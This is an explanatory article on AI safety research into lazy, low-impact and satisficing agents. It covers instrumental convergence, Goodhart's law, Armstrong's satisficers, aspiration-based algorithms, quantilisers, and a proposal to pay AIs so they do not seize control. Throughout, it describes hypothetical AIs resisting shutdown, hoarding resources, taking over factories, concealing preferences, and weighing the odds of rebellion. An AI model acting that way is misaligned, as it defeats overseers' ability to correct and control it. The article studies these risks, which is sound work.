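# Whether a superintelligence could be made lazy or low-impact, and stay so

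## What would make an AI lazy or low-impact?

A lazy or low-impact AI is one designed to settle for a good enough result, search less hard for the best plan, do little work, or change little in the world beyond its task. Researchers have proposed such designs mainly for superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, including planning and building other AIs. Many of the behaviours people fear from a superintelligence, such as seizing resources or resisting shutdown, would come from pursuing an ordinary goal too hard. An AI that did only a modest amount and left its surroundings much as they were would have little reason to do either. It is uncertain whether anyone can build such an AI, and whether its restraint would last once it became more capable.

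### Goals and maximisers

Work on these designs usually takes its model of a goal from economics. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Since an agent seldom knows for certain what an action will bring about, it ranks actions by expected utility: the average of how good the outcomes of an action are by some goal, weighted by their probabilities. For an action a and its possible outcomes o,

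EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

A maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose an AI has to keep spam out of an office's mail, and its utility is the number of spam messages it stops out of the hundred that will arrive tomorrow. It can sort the mail by its wording, with a 90% chance of stopping all hundred and a 10% chance of stopping only eighty. Or it can switch off the mail server for the day, with a 99% chance of stopping all hundred and a 1% chance that a technician restarts the server at once and all the spam gets through. Sorting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98, and switching off the server has an expected utility of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99. An AI that maximises expected utility therefore switches off the server, to stop one more spam message on average. The wanted mail that the office loses doesn't affect the choice,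 because the utility function has no term for it.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro thought that an advanced AI would be a maximiser. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference speech, Omohundro (2009) appeals to a theorem that any agent must behave as if it maximised some expected utility, or else be open to exploitation. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles and end up no better off by its own standards. He argued that a self-improving AI would look for such flaws in itself and remove them.

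The argument is weaker than it first seems. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, considered the parallel case of an agent whose probabilities are inconsistent, and found no strong general reason for it to remove every inconsistency. An agent that expects no clever bookmaker to exploit them, or that simply declines to bet, loses little by leaving them in place and saves itself the effort of fixing them. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pointed out that the picture of a superintelligence as a rational, utility-directed agent began as an idealised model of human decision makers. The maximiser is best treated as a limiting case that shows what happens when an agent pursues a goal without restraint.

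### Why a harmless goal can turn dangerous

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe how a goal that is harmless in a weak AI can be dangerous in a powerful one, which has more ways to achieve it. An AI of modest power, with the goal of filtering the spam in one account, will analyse incoming messages and block some of them, because it can do nothing more effective. A very powerful AI could meet the same goal by shutting down the internet. It could also meet the goal "Cure this person's cancer" by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. Designers can add safety clauses, starting with a ban on killing anyone, but the more influence the AI has, the more clauses it needs. For example, it must also be forbidden to imprison people or cause a loss of happiness or liberty.

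*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a general mechanism behind these cases. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task. In the paper's example, a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its way. The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not call for. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can penalise breaking it, but cannot list everything in the room that the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because they disturb an environment that may already reflect what people want.

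Some intermediate aims help with almost any goal, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro argued that, unless its makers take special precautions, the robot will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this without malice, because it can't play chess if it is switched off. Bostrom generalized the point and listed five aims that would serve a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. A modest goal does not prevent this behavior. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the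 specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. His argument assumes that the extra checks use up nothing that matters to the agent, and he allows that agents that can't expand easily, or that have rivals of similar strength, may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources.

The other standard reason for restraint is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Its popular form runs: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In AI the measure is a proxy, the measurable goal given to an AI in place of what people want, and the trouble grows with optimisation pressure, the strength of the search for high scores, whether by an agent's planning or by training.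 *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out four ways in which a proxy can fail:

- In the regressional case the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone.
- In the extremal case, hard optimisation leads outside the range where the correlation held. Spam stopped is a fair guide to an office's convenience across ordinary filters, and no guide at all once the server is off.
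- In the causal case the proxy and the goal share a common cause, so that pushing up the first does nothing for the second.
- In the adversarial case an agent actively manipulates the proxy.

Experiments with weak systems may not reveal adversarial behaviour at all. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how language models over-optimise a learned proxy, warns against extrapolating its results because its models were not powerful enough to carry out adversarial strategies.

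How much harm comes from optimising a proxy depends on how the proxy errs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the error distribution, that is, on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) gives conditions under which leaving anything out of an objective makes the outcome arbitrarily bad, and takes this as theoretical support for designs that avoid impact. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. That is a good reason to want a limit, but it also makes the limit hard to set, since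 a developer who cannot locate the breaking point cannot show that a given cap lies below it.

### Four places to put a limit

A designer can limit an agent's target, search, effort or effects. Each limit has an everyday counterpart, and the spam filter example shows how differently the four work.

A person selling a house may decide beforehand to take the first offer above £300,000, and stop showing the house when it comes. An AI whose target is limited in this way is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any action that meets a set threshold. With a threshold of 95 expected messages, the AI in the office could sort the mail, which scores 98, or switch off the server, which scores 99. The threshold allows both because it sets a minimum for what a plan achieves but no maximum.

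Mild optimisation means any design that limits how hard an agent searches for the best plan. The agent may miss the best plan, but it is also less likely to choose a risky one. One version is the quantiliser, which picks at random from the best fraction of a set of ordinary actions. Another version limits where the agent searches. *Minimality principle*, an article on the forum LessWrong, suggests an AI whose routine operations look for strategies within a single domain, while searches across all domains are rare and visible to the programmers. For example, a spam filter that considered only rules for sorting messages would never find a plan that involved the server's off switch.

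An AI's effort could be limited by capping the computing time, energy or money it uses on a task, so that it does what it can within the cap and then stops. This differs from limiting its search for a plan, since a brief search can find a plan that takes years to carry out. Limiting effort also doesn't ensure low impact, because a plan that takes a moment to carry out can change a great deal. For example, an AI that cared only about sparing itself work might well switch off the mail server with one command rather than read a hundred messages.

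To make an AI do its task and leave everything else as it was, a designer needs an impact measure, a formula that scores how much the AI changes the world. The designer subtracts that score from the AI's score for its goal. Amodei and colleagues also mention giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact. If the penalty were ten points for a day without mail and nothing for sorting, the server plan's score would fall from 99 to 89 and the AI would sort instead. This works only if the formula counts the outage as a large change.

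None of these limits can replace the others. *Mild optimization*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of an AI that has to paint one car pink. With only an impact penalty, the AI may try so hard to reduce its impact to zero that it causes other problems. With only a limit on search, it may still happen upon a plan that covers galaxies in pink cars. With only an easily reached goal, it may go to extreme lengths to make success slightly more certain. The article therefore recommends combining all three, partly because a milder search is less likely to exploit a subtle flaw in the impact measure.

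### The history of the proposal

The idea of settling for enough goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in the 1950s that people and other organisms "satisfice" because they cannot work out the best choice. AI researchers later took up the idea as a way to restrain very powerful AI. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined it in a series of LessWrong posts tagged *Satisficer*. The title of the first, from October 2011, states his objection: *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His paper with Levinstein on low impact followed in 2015. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues included side effects among five practical research problems, and another research agenda that year included mild optimisation. Between 2018 and 2021 researchers turned low impact into formulas for learning agents. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) review the main ones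 in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. These include relative reachability, which counts the states an agent has made harder to reach, and attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. They judged the early results promising but the important challenges unsolved. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raised the most sweeping objection with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, predicts that training could make an AI act lazy but that the laziness would not hold at superintelligence.

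### What "robust" means

Nobody in this debate doubts that an AI can behave lazily for a while. People disagree about whether that laziness is robust, which depends on four tests.

First, the disposition has to hold as the AI becomes more capable. Arbital's *Low impact* explains how an impact penalty could stop working as the AI improves. An early system may model the world with few causal links, so some plans appear to disturb much less than others. A later, more accurate model may connect every action to everything in its future. If every plan then gets the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects which one the AI chooses.

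For an AI to stay lazy or low-impact, that disposition must carry over to every successor, meaning any AI that it builds or turns itself into through self-modification. Omohundro doubted that barriers to self-modification would ensure this. He suggested that even an AI with a built-in revulsion against changing its own code might build proxy agents to run the altered computations instead.

Developers can also accidentally undo the restraint when they train a system for new skills or harder tasks. A robust disposition would survive that training, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the restraint to be a "surface patch" that fails by the time developers have made the AI capable enough to cure cancer.

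Finally, the restraint has to hold even when the agent uses its full ability to search for loopholes. Arbital notes that when an imperfect penalty keeps an agent from a high score, the agent has a reason to find a plan that does much the same thing as the penalized one but that the formula fails to count.

A weak system can pass all four tests because it lacks the ability to fail them. For example, it may be unable to write the software needed to build a successor, or to plan well enough to find loopholes. Good behaviour is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the system could have broken its restraint and did not.

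## Does an AI that aims only for "enough" stop there?

Whether an AI with a limited target stops once it has enough depends on the rule its designer writes. Researchers use "satisficing" for at least three different rules, which lead to different behaviour.

### Three rules with one name

Simon's satisficer looks at options one at a time and stops at the first acceptable one. A comment on Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) writes this rule formally. Options come up in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, a function u scores each one, and the agent takes the first xₜ whose score u(xₜ) is at least the threshold u₀. Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) gives the example of a traveller who wants a hotel room for no more than $150. Rooms at $149, $100 and $1 are equally acceptable, and a rewards programme makes no difference, because the traveller did not set out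 to get one.

In AI safety research, a satisficer usually has a threshold of expected utility but no set order for considering its options. Armstrong's usual example is an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose threshold is 9. If it has made either ten paperclips or none, it reaches the threshold once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9.

An agent with a capped utility is still a maximiser. If its utility is the number of clips, capped at 9, it looks for the plan with the highest expected utility. The cap applies to each possible outcome before the agent averages them, whereas Armstrong's threshold applies to the average.

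The difference appears when the agent can choose among several plans. The first plan in the table is Armstrong's case, and the last is a lottery that one of his readers proposed. The other two are for comparison. Any plan that fails produces no clips.

| Plan | Chance of success | Clips if it succeeds | Expected clips | Expected capped utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the clip machine once | 90% | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
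| Run it, recount the clips and lock them away | 99.9% | 10 | 9.99 | 8.991 |
| Take over a factory | 99.99% | 1,000,000 | 999,900 | 8.9991 |
| Play the lottery | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰¹ | 10 | almost 0 |

An agent with a threshold of 9 expected clips accepts any of the four plans, including a lottery that will almost certainly leave it with nothing. The capped maximiser rejects the lottery but takes over the factory, because that gives it the best chance of having nine clips, even though it has no use for a tenth. An agent with Simon's stopping rule takes whichever plan comes up first.

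### Why a cap does not end the effort

If p is the chance of making at least nine clips, the capped agent's expected utility is 9p. Raising p from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 0.0081 of a clip, and raising it to 0.99999 adds another 0.00081. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the agent keeps checking as long as checking carries no penalty, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips.

A designer could penalize effort. If each round of checks subtracted 0.001 of a clip from the agent's score, the agent would carry out the round that raises p from 0.999 to 0.9999 and skip the next one. But the penalty ends the checking only if it covers everything that matters. The agent would still carry out a round that used up other people's electricity if that round carried no penalty.

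An AI can also keep working because the result has to last. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares only about painting one particular car red. After painting it, the AI could spend more energy on making sure that the car was red, and build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. Although the goal is modest, no amount of protection can guarantee that the car will stay red forever.

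A threshold on expected utility avoids this problem. In the discussion below Armstrong's *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, a reader asks what would stop an AI from gathering ever more resources to raise its chance of staying in its target range from 99.9% to 99.999%. The reply is that nothing stops it, but nothing requires it either. Suppose the target range is 0.8 to 1, and a plan has a 90% chance of a utility of 1, and otherwise 0. Its expected utility is 0.9, so it is already acceptable. If the agent suspects that its sensors or calculations are wrong, its estimate may fall slightly, to perhaps 0.89, but that is still within the range, so more certainty would gain it nothing. However, the agent may still choose the drastic plan, because the threshold doesn't rule it out.

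### Why a threshold leaves behaviour undefined

Armstrong objects that a threshold determines which plans are good enough, but not which of them the agent will choose. In his example from March 2015, an agent needs an expected utility of at least 0.5, which it can get by pressing a button within the next minute to make one paperclip. The agent could press the button and do nothing else. It could also send out another machine to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button, or force people on Reddit to invent creative ways of pressing it. It could also turn itself into a maximiser, since a maximiser would press the button too. All of these plans meet the threshold, so the agent's goal gives it no reason to prefer the harmless one.

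Most people picture a satisficer as an agent that does the least it can get away with. Simon's rule can produce that behaviour if the options come up in the right order. The comment that set out the rule suggests sorting them by a measure n of effort and harm to others. An AI that has to keep a room at the right brightness would then consider adjusting the curtains early on, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never get that far. In effect, the agent solves

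minimise n(x), subject to u(x) ≥ u₀.

This would work, but the restraint now comes from n, which the designer still has to define. Limiting effort alone would not be enough. Another reader pointed out that people tacitly assume it takes effort to disrupt the world. If "make ten paperclips" and "make ten paperclips and kill all humans" take about the same effort, an agent may settle on whichever it finds first. Armstrong agreed and said he was trying to penalise such additions directly.

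Undefined behaviour isn't necessarily dangerous. If nearly all the plans an agent considers are ordinary, the first acceptable one will probably be ordinary too. But that depends on how the agent searches, which the threshold doesn't control, and a superintelligence could think of a much larger number of drastic plans than a weak system could.

### Armstrong's limited satisficer

*Defining a limited satisficer* lists the features that a properly restrained agent ought to have. Armstrong describes most of them from the perspective of other agents. Let S(u) be the satisficer, with utility function u, and suppose that many other agents each maximise some unrelated goal v. These agents should gain little by trading with S(u) or by changing its goal to theirs, and its existence should have little effect on how well they can expect to do. S(u) should also neither effectively help an agent that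 maximises u nor effectively resist one that minimises u.

An ordinary threshold doesn't provide the last feature. As a reader objected, a satisficer does little while its threshold is met, but it will use everything it has to fight back if an enemy makes the threshold hard to reach. Armstrong replied that he wanted to avoid exactly this behaviour. His satisficer would have no fixed threshold. What counted as enough would depend on how easy u was to increase, much as people look at what is achievable before deciding what to settle for.

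In *Creating a satisficer*, Armstrong (2015) proposes a way to get such an agent without writing out every feature. One AI designs the satisficer and another can veto the design. The designer aims for high u and low v, but doesn't yet know what these utility functions are. The verifier aims for high v and gives u only very slight weight. The designer has no reason to propose a satisficer that would raise v much, and the verifier rejects any that would lower v much. Since v could be almost anything, the designer should end up with a satisficer that achieves u and leaves nearly everything else alone.

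A commenter called jessicata found two weaknesses. The first is that if none of the goals the designer considers resembles human values, a satisficer could destroy what people care about without changing the expected value of any v. Armstrong answered that killing or lobotomising everyone would make the world much easier for almost any other agent to take over, so it would change the expected value of many goals. The second weakness, which is harder to answer, is that the satisficer could hold a lottery among agents with different goals, where some want more of a given v and others want less, and let the winner take over the world. With the right odds, the expected value of almost every v would stay the same, but the winner would very probably have no regard for human values.

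### A ceiling as well as a floor

Armstrong also tried adding a ceiling to the threshold, in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017). His "doubly bounded satisficer" has two bounds, q and r, and must choose a plan such that

q ≤ E(U) ≤ r.

If the maximum lies above r, maximising is no longer allowed.

Some of these agents behave unlike any maximiser. Suppose an agent will see two numbers, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its utility will be whichever it chooses. Choosing at random gives an expected utility of 1/2, and always choosing the higher number gives 2/3. The agent could get an expected utility between these by choosing the higher number when both are above 1/2, and choosing at random otherwise. Armstrong points out that no natural utility function would lead a maximiser to choose this way. (He puts the policy's expected utility at 19/48, but that must be a slip, because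 the policy never does worse on average than choosing at random. The correct figure is 25/48.)

*Agents that don't become maximisers* describes an even odder case, in which an agent has to keep its expected utility between 4 and 6. It has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, but one will be removed at random, and the agent must say in advance which it would choose from each remaining pair. If it always takes the 5 when it can, its expected utility is either 3⅓ or 6⅔, both out of range. It can succeed by choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, which averages exactly 5. These preferences are circular, which is the kind of flaw that Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to remove, but here the agent's goal requires them.

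Armstrong calls the doubly bounded satisficer "not useful for anything directly" because a ceiling on the average doesn't rule out an extreme plan combined with deliberate inefficiency. For example, an agent whose expected number of clips must be between 8.5 and 9.5 could take over the factory and make a million clips with a probability of nine in a million, and otherwise make none. Its expected number of clips would be exactly 9.

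One reader suggested limiting the spread of outcomes as well as the average. That would rule out this gamble, whose standard deviation is about 3,000 clips, compared with 3 for running the clip machine once. But the agent could still meet its goal exactly by taking over the factory, making a million clips and melting down all but nine, which would leave the factory's owners no better off.

### Aspiration-based designs

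Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads a project to build agents that aim at a target instead of maximising anything. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, start with a single quantity, such as the number of apples in a household. The agent's "aspiration" is the value that this quantity should reach on average. The agent has a model of its task that contains all the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of every result. From this it works out the range of averages that it could still achieve from each situation and after each action. Then it proceeds as follows:

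1. For each action, the agent sets an aspiration. This is the current target if the action can still lead to it on average, and otherwise the nearest value that it can lead to.
2. It picks one action whose aspiration E⁻ is at or below the target E, and another whose aspiration E⁺ is at or above it.
3. It takes the higher action with probability p = (E − E⁻) / (E⁺ − E⁻), and otherwise the lower one. If the two aspirations are equal, any p will do.
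4. It observes the new situation and sets a new target. If the action's aspiration lay a quarter of the way along the action's range, the new target lies a quarter of the way along the new situation's range.

In the paper's example, a robot butler wants to get 2.5 apples on average from a shopping trip. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the robot can buy one or two packs. If it walks, it will average between three and six apples. If it takes public transport, it has a one in three chance of arriving too late, so it will average between two and four. If it stays home, it gets none.

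Suppose the robot picks staying at home and walking as its two candidates. Walking yields at least three apples on average, so its aspiration is 3, and the robot walks with probability 2.5/3 = 5/6. At the market it buys one pack, so it averages 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples. If public transport is one of the candidates, the robot takes it for certain, because 2.5 is within the range for public transport, which is two to four. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way through that range, the target on arrival is a quarter of the way from three to six, or 3.75. The robot then buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4. It arrives only two times in three, so the average is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

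Heitzig and his colleagues prove that the algorithm hits its target on average if the target was achievable at the start and the model correctly predicts the results of actions. The proof works backwards from the end of the task and shows that every step preserves the average.

This guarantee covers only the average. If the robot can get at most one apple a day for two days and wants one in total, it may toss a coin each day to decide whether to get one. It then has a one in four chance of ending with no apples and the same chance of ending with two. Heitzig and colleagues give the example of an AI that has to restore the Earth's pre-industrial climate. It could achieve the right average temperature by choosing at random, with suitable odds, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm is designed to avoid such extremes, but a method that always chose between the highest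 and lowest possible totals could satisfy the same guarantee.

Any safety therefore has to come from how the agent picks its two candidate actions. An aspiration has an advantage over maximising here, because many policies will hit a moderate target and the designer can choose among them by other criteria, while usually only one policy, or very few, will maximise a quantity. But simple criteria can fail. The team considered an agent that wanted 14 apples within a week, could harvest up to six a day, and looked only one step ahead when choosing its actions. One rule, meant to keep its targets moderate, led it to harvest six apples on each of the first two days. Another, meant to keep its daily harvest moderate, led it to do nothing for four days and then harvest the maximum on the last two.

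Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several quantities at once. The target becomes a region of acceptable averages. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for no more than €1 each. At every step, the agent chooses a smaller or shifted region that it can still reach as the target for the next step. It approximates the set of reachable averages by a simple shape, whose corners come from a few reference policies, to keep the calculation manageable. Preparation time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations.

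The proof covers tasks with a finite number of situations, which the agent can observe fully and never returns to after leaving. It also depends on a correct model, but an AI in the real world would have to learn its model and would get some of it wrong. Dumas and Heitzig (2023), in *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, tried an earlier version that learned from experience. That version showed promise on the simplest test, a repeated choice among slot machines with unknown payouts, but fell short in more complex settings.

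### Whether one insatiable preference is enough

So far the agent has had a single goal that its designer wrote down, but the AI systems that companies train are likely to have many preferences that nobody chose. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such systems are much less likely to be content. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but she stops caring about oxygen once she has enough. Her wish for wealth, or for a better world, may have no limit. Someone with both kinds of preference can never be fully satisfied, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of an AI.

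The argument is easy to put in symbols. Let C be the total value of all the preferences that can be satisfied, r the resources spent on one that can't, and w its weight:

V = C + w × r.

Once C has reached its maximum, the AI can increase V only by increasing r, however small w is, as long as w is above zero. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the leftover preference need not be for more of something. It is enough if the AI can never be certain it has achieved one of its goals, or if it wants to defend one thing until the end of time.

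The formula shows what the AI would like if it could get resources without giving up or risking anything, but not how much it would give up or risk to get them. An AI with a tiny w and a comfortable position has little to gain from a dangerous attempt to seize more. Yudkowsky and Soares's reply concerns an AI strong enough to face little danger. Such an AI would have to give up only a little to leave people alone, but it would still need a reason to do so. They compare this with chimpanzees, which are endangered because people want land and wood, even though many people also care about chimpanzees. Even an AI that could be fully satisfied might need a whole solar system first, and would start by using up the Earth.

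The argument also assumes that the AI has preferences about the world as a whole. The essay *Decision theory doesn’t prove that useful strong AIs will …* disputes this. Chess programs are far better than any human and play as hard as they can, but only within the game. They never try to get more computers to play on, even though that could improve their play. The essay also describes how an agent could avoid exploitation without ranking every possible state of the world, by refusing any action that, combined with its earlier ones, would guarantee a loss. This shows that high ability doesn't logically require an insatiable interest in the world. It's less clear that the same would be true of an AI that runs companies or does research, since that work can't be confined to a game.

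Another way to limit a preference is to make the future count for less. In the online discussion of a 2026 proposal by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, a commenter suggested giving an AI a deliberately harmless preference: that a tungsten cube should stand on a certain desk. Its utility would be

U = ∫₀^∞ e^(−0.231t) × c(t) dt,

where t is the time in years and c(t) is 1 while the cube is on the desk and 0 otherwise. The value of a year with the cube halves every three years. Half of all the possible utility therefore comes from the first three years, which the commenter took as the period when the AI would be in use, and only about 0.1% comes from the time after the first thirty. This AI would have almost no reason to build defences against something that might happen in a million years.

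An AI that discounts the future still gains from more certainty about the near future. For the first three years, raising the chance that the cube stays in place from 0.999 to 0.9999 is still worth something. If the AI could take control of the office within a week at no risk, it would gain slightly by doing so. But if a failed attempt might lead to the loss of the cube, trying would not be worth the risk.

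### Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

The proposal in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) relies on the same kind of bet. It assumes that training will give AI systems some preferences that their developers didn't intend. Some of these may be easy to satisfy, such as a wish for a high score on each task. The author compares them to hunger, which doesn't make anyone a bad person but would lead most people to lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

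The developer first has to find out what the AI wants by offering it a series of real choices. Each choice is between a guaranteed payment S and a gamble with a 99% chance of whichever cheap reward the AI wants most and a 1% chance of some neutral outcome. The developer adjusts S until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two. From then on, the developer pays the AI S after every task unless it catches the AI undermining human control, and may add a small bonus for good work.

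If the AI values the best cheap outcome at 1 and the neutral outcome at 0, then S is worth 0.99 to it. Let b be the probability, in the AI's estimate, that the developer will keep its promise, and let s be the probability that an attempt to seize control would succeed. An AI with only cheap preferences would make the attempt only if

s > 0.99 × b.

With b at 0.9, the AI would need a chance of success above 89% to rebel. Without the payments, an AI that expected a value of only 0.1 from cooperating might rebel even if its chance of success were just above 10%.

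The author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. The model had to answer a question about American history, and could choose either a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it declined to choose. It generally denied having preferences. Two attempts with one model can't show whether this denial was true, and the author suspects a model may hide its preferences if it thinks developers would disapprove. The author thinks the biggest obstacle at present is probably finding out what an AI wants.

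The proposal is meant for earlier systems that can't yet overpower their developers and whose help with safety research is valuable. Even these systems may not believe that the payments will continue, or may overestimate their chance of winning. The author doesn't claim that the proposal would work for a superintelligence. An AI vastly more powerful than humanity could have a chance of winning close to 1, and then no payment would deter it.

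The payments could also make matters worse. Suppose 90% of what drives an AI is easy to satisfy and the other 10% is a wish for power. Once the easy part is satisfied, the wish for power guides nearly everything the AI does. The earlier argument about one insatiable preference therefore also applies to a system of ordinary ability. The author thinks the AI would still be more cautious than one driven only by ambition, because it would lose its payments if caught. But a developer would need good evidence that nearly all of the AI's unintended preferences were easy to satisfy, which is harder to get than evidence that some of them are.

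A satisfied AI might also become lazy in the ordinary sense. If it kept working after its code had failed ten tests because it wanted a high score, it may give up sooner once that score is guaranteed. The author suggests that a little extra training could restore its effort, but warns that the training might also make the AI harder to satisfy, so that the guaranteed score would no longer be enough.

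## Can an AI be made to search less hard for the best plan?

A threshold or an aspiration sets how much an agent should achieve but not which plan it should use. A designer can also limit the choice of plan directly, so that the agent rarely picks an extraordinary one. The best-known design of this kind is the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarised the design shortly before Taylor's paper appeared at a workshop in 2016.

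### How a quantiliser chooses

A quantiliser has a proxy for scoring actions, a base distribution and a fraction q. The base distribution is the set of ordinary actions, with their probabilities. For example, it could contain everything a person might do in the agent's position, weighted by how likely a person is to do it. The agent then works as follows:

1. It draws a large number of actions from the base distribution, so that common actions turn up often and rare ones seldom.
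2. It works out the expected score of each action by the proxy, and sorts them from best to worst.
3. It keeps the top fraction q and discards the rest.
4. It picks one of the remaining actions at random and carries it out.

With q at 1% and 10,000 draws, the agent picks at random from the best 100. If q is 100%, it keeps every draw and imitates people. As q approaches 0, the agent becomes a maximiser, but only over actions that have some probability in the base distribution.

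MIRI gives the example of an AI told to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by giving people some other fatal disease. A maximiser with a badly written goal would choose this plan if the plan scored best. A quantiliser would seldom choose it, because hardly any doctor would do such a thing.

The main argument for the design is a guarantee about harm. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. The actions that the agent keeps have a total base probability of q. It chooses among them in proportion to their base probabilities, so each one has to be divided by q to make the total equal 1:

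Q(a) = γ(a) / q if the agent keeps a, and Q(a) = 0 if it doesn't.

(If several actions tie at the cut-off, the agent keeps only part of their probability.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

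A quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of an agent that just imitates people, which means at most ten times when q is 10% and a hundred times when q is 1%. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm consists of or which actions cause it.

Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected score under the same limit. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely, the expected score is highest when the top-scoring action's probability is raised to its limit, then the next one's, and so on until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantiliser does. An agent that exceeds the limit for even one action loses the guarantee, since all the harm might come from that action. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work. The theorem applies when a designer can specify a policy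 known to be safe, but knows nothing about the possible harms except that they are never negative.

### One decision and a thousand

The maximiser in the spam filter example switched off the office's mail server. Suppose a human technician would do this in one case in a million. A quantiliser with q set to 1% would do it with a probability of at most 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

An AI in regular use makes many decisions, however. Over 1,000 independent ones, the chance that it switches off the server at least once is up to

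1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%,

compared with about 0.1% for the technician. An office could live with that, but nobody would accept a 9.5% chance of a plan that killed everyone. To keep the risk over 1,000 decisions below one in a million, the disastrous plan would need a base probability below about one in a hundred billion per decision.

The calculation assumes that each decision does its harm separately. Taylor noted that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, where the harm may come from a combination of choices. Suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and wants a high total, and the base distribution makes all numbers equally likely. If the agent quantilises each choice separately with q at 12.5%, both numbers will be above 0.875. Under the base distribution that happens one time in 64, so any harm that requires both numbers to be that high becomes 64 times as likely.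 If the agent quantilises the pair as a single decision, the factor is at most 8.

With more choices, the gap becomes enormous. An AI might file 1,000 messages, each in one of two folders, where the order of the folders could spell out a computer program that another machine would run. People use each folder half the time, so no single choice can become more than twice as likely. Any particular sequence has a base probability of 1 in 2^1000, but an agent allowed to double the probability of every choice could produce it with certainty.

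The natural remedy is to quantilise over whole plans. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) describes a planner that picks its actions one at a time, with the probabilities for each depending on the actions already chosen, so that the complete plan comes from the quantilised distribution. A reader doubted that an agent could often split up its plans this way exactly, rather than approximately.

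Even if it could, a long plan would gain little from a moderate q. Gillen measures optimisation power by how many times an agent can halve its list of options. Choosing from the top 1% (q = 0.01) takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, halvings. Spread over 1,000 decisions, that is less than a hundredth of a halving each, so the agent would hardly do better than the people it imitates. A smaller q would make the agent more useful but weaken the guarantee by the same factor as q shrinks.

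### Is a quantiliser just a maximiser with a short plan?

Each halving of q corresponds to one bit of information. An objection to the whole design builds on this, arguing that a quantiliser is, for practical purposes, a perfect optimiser whose plan must fit in log₂(1/q) bits.

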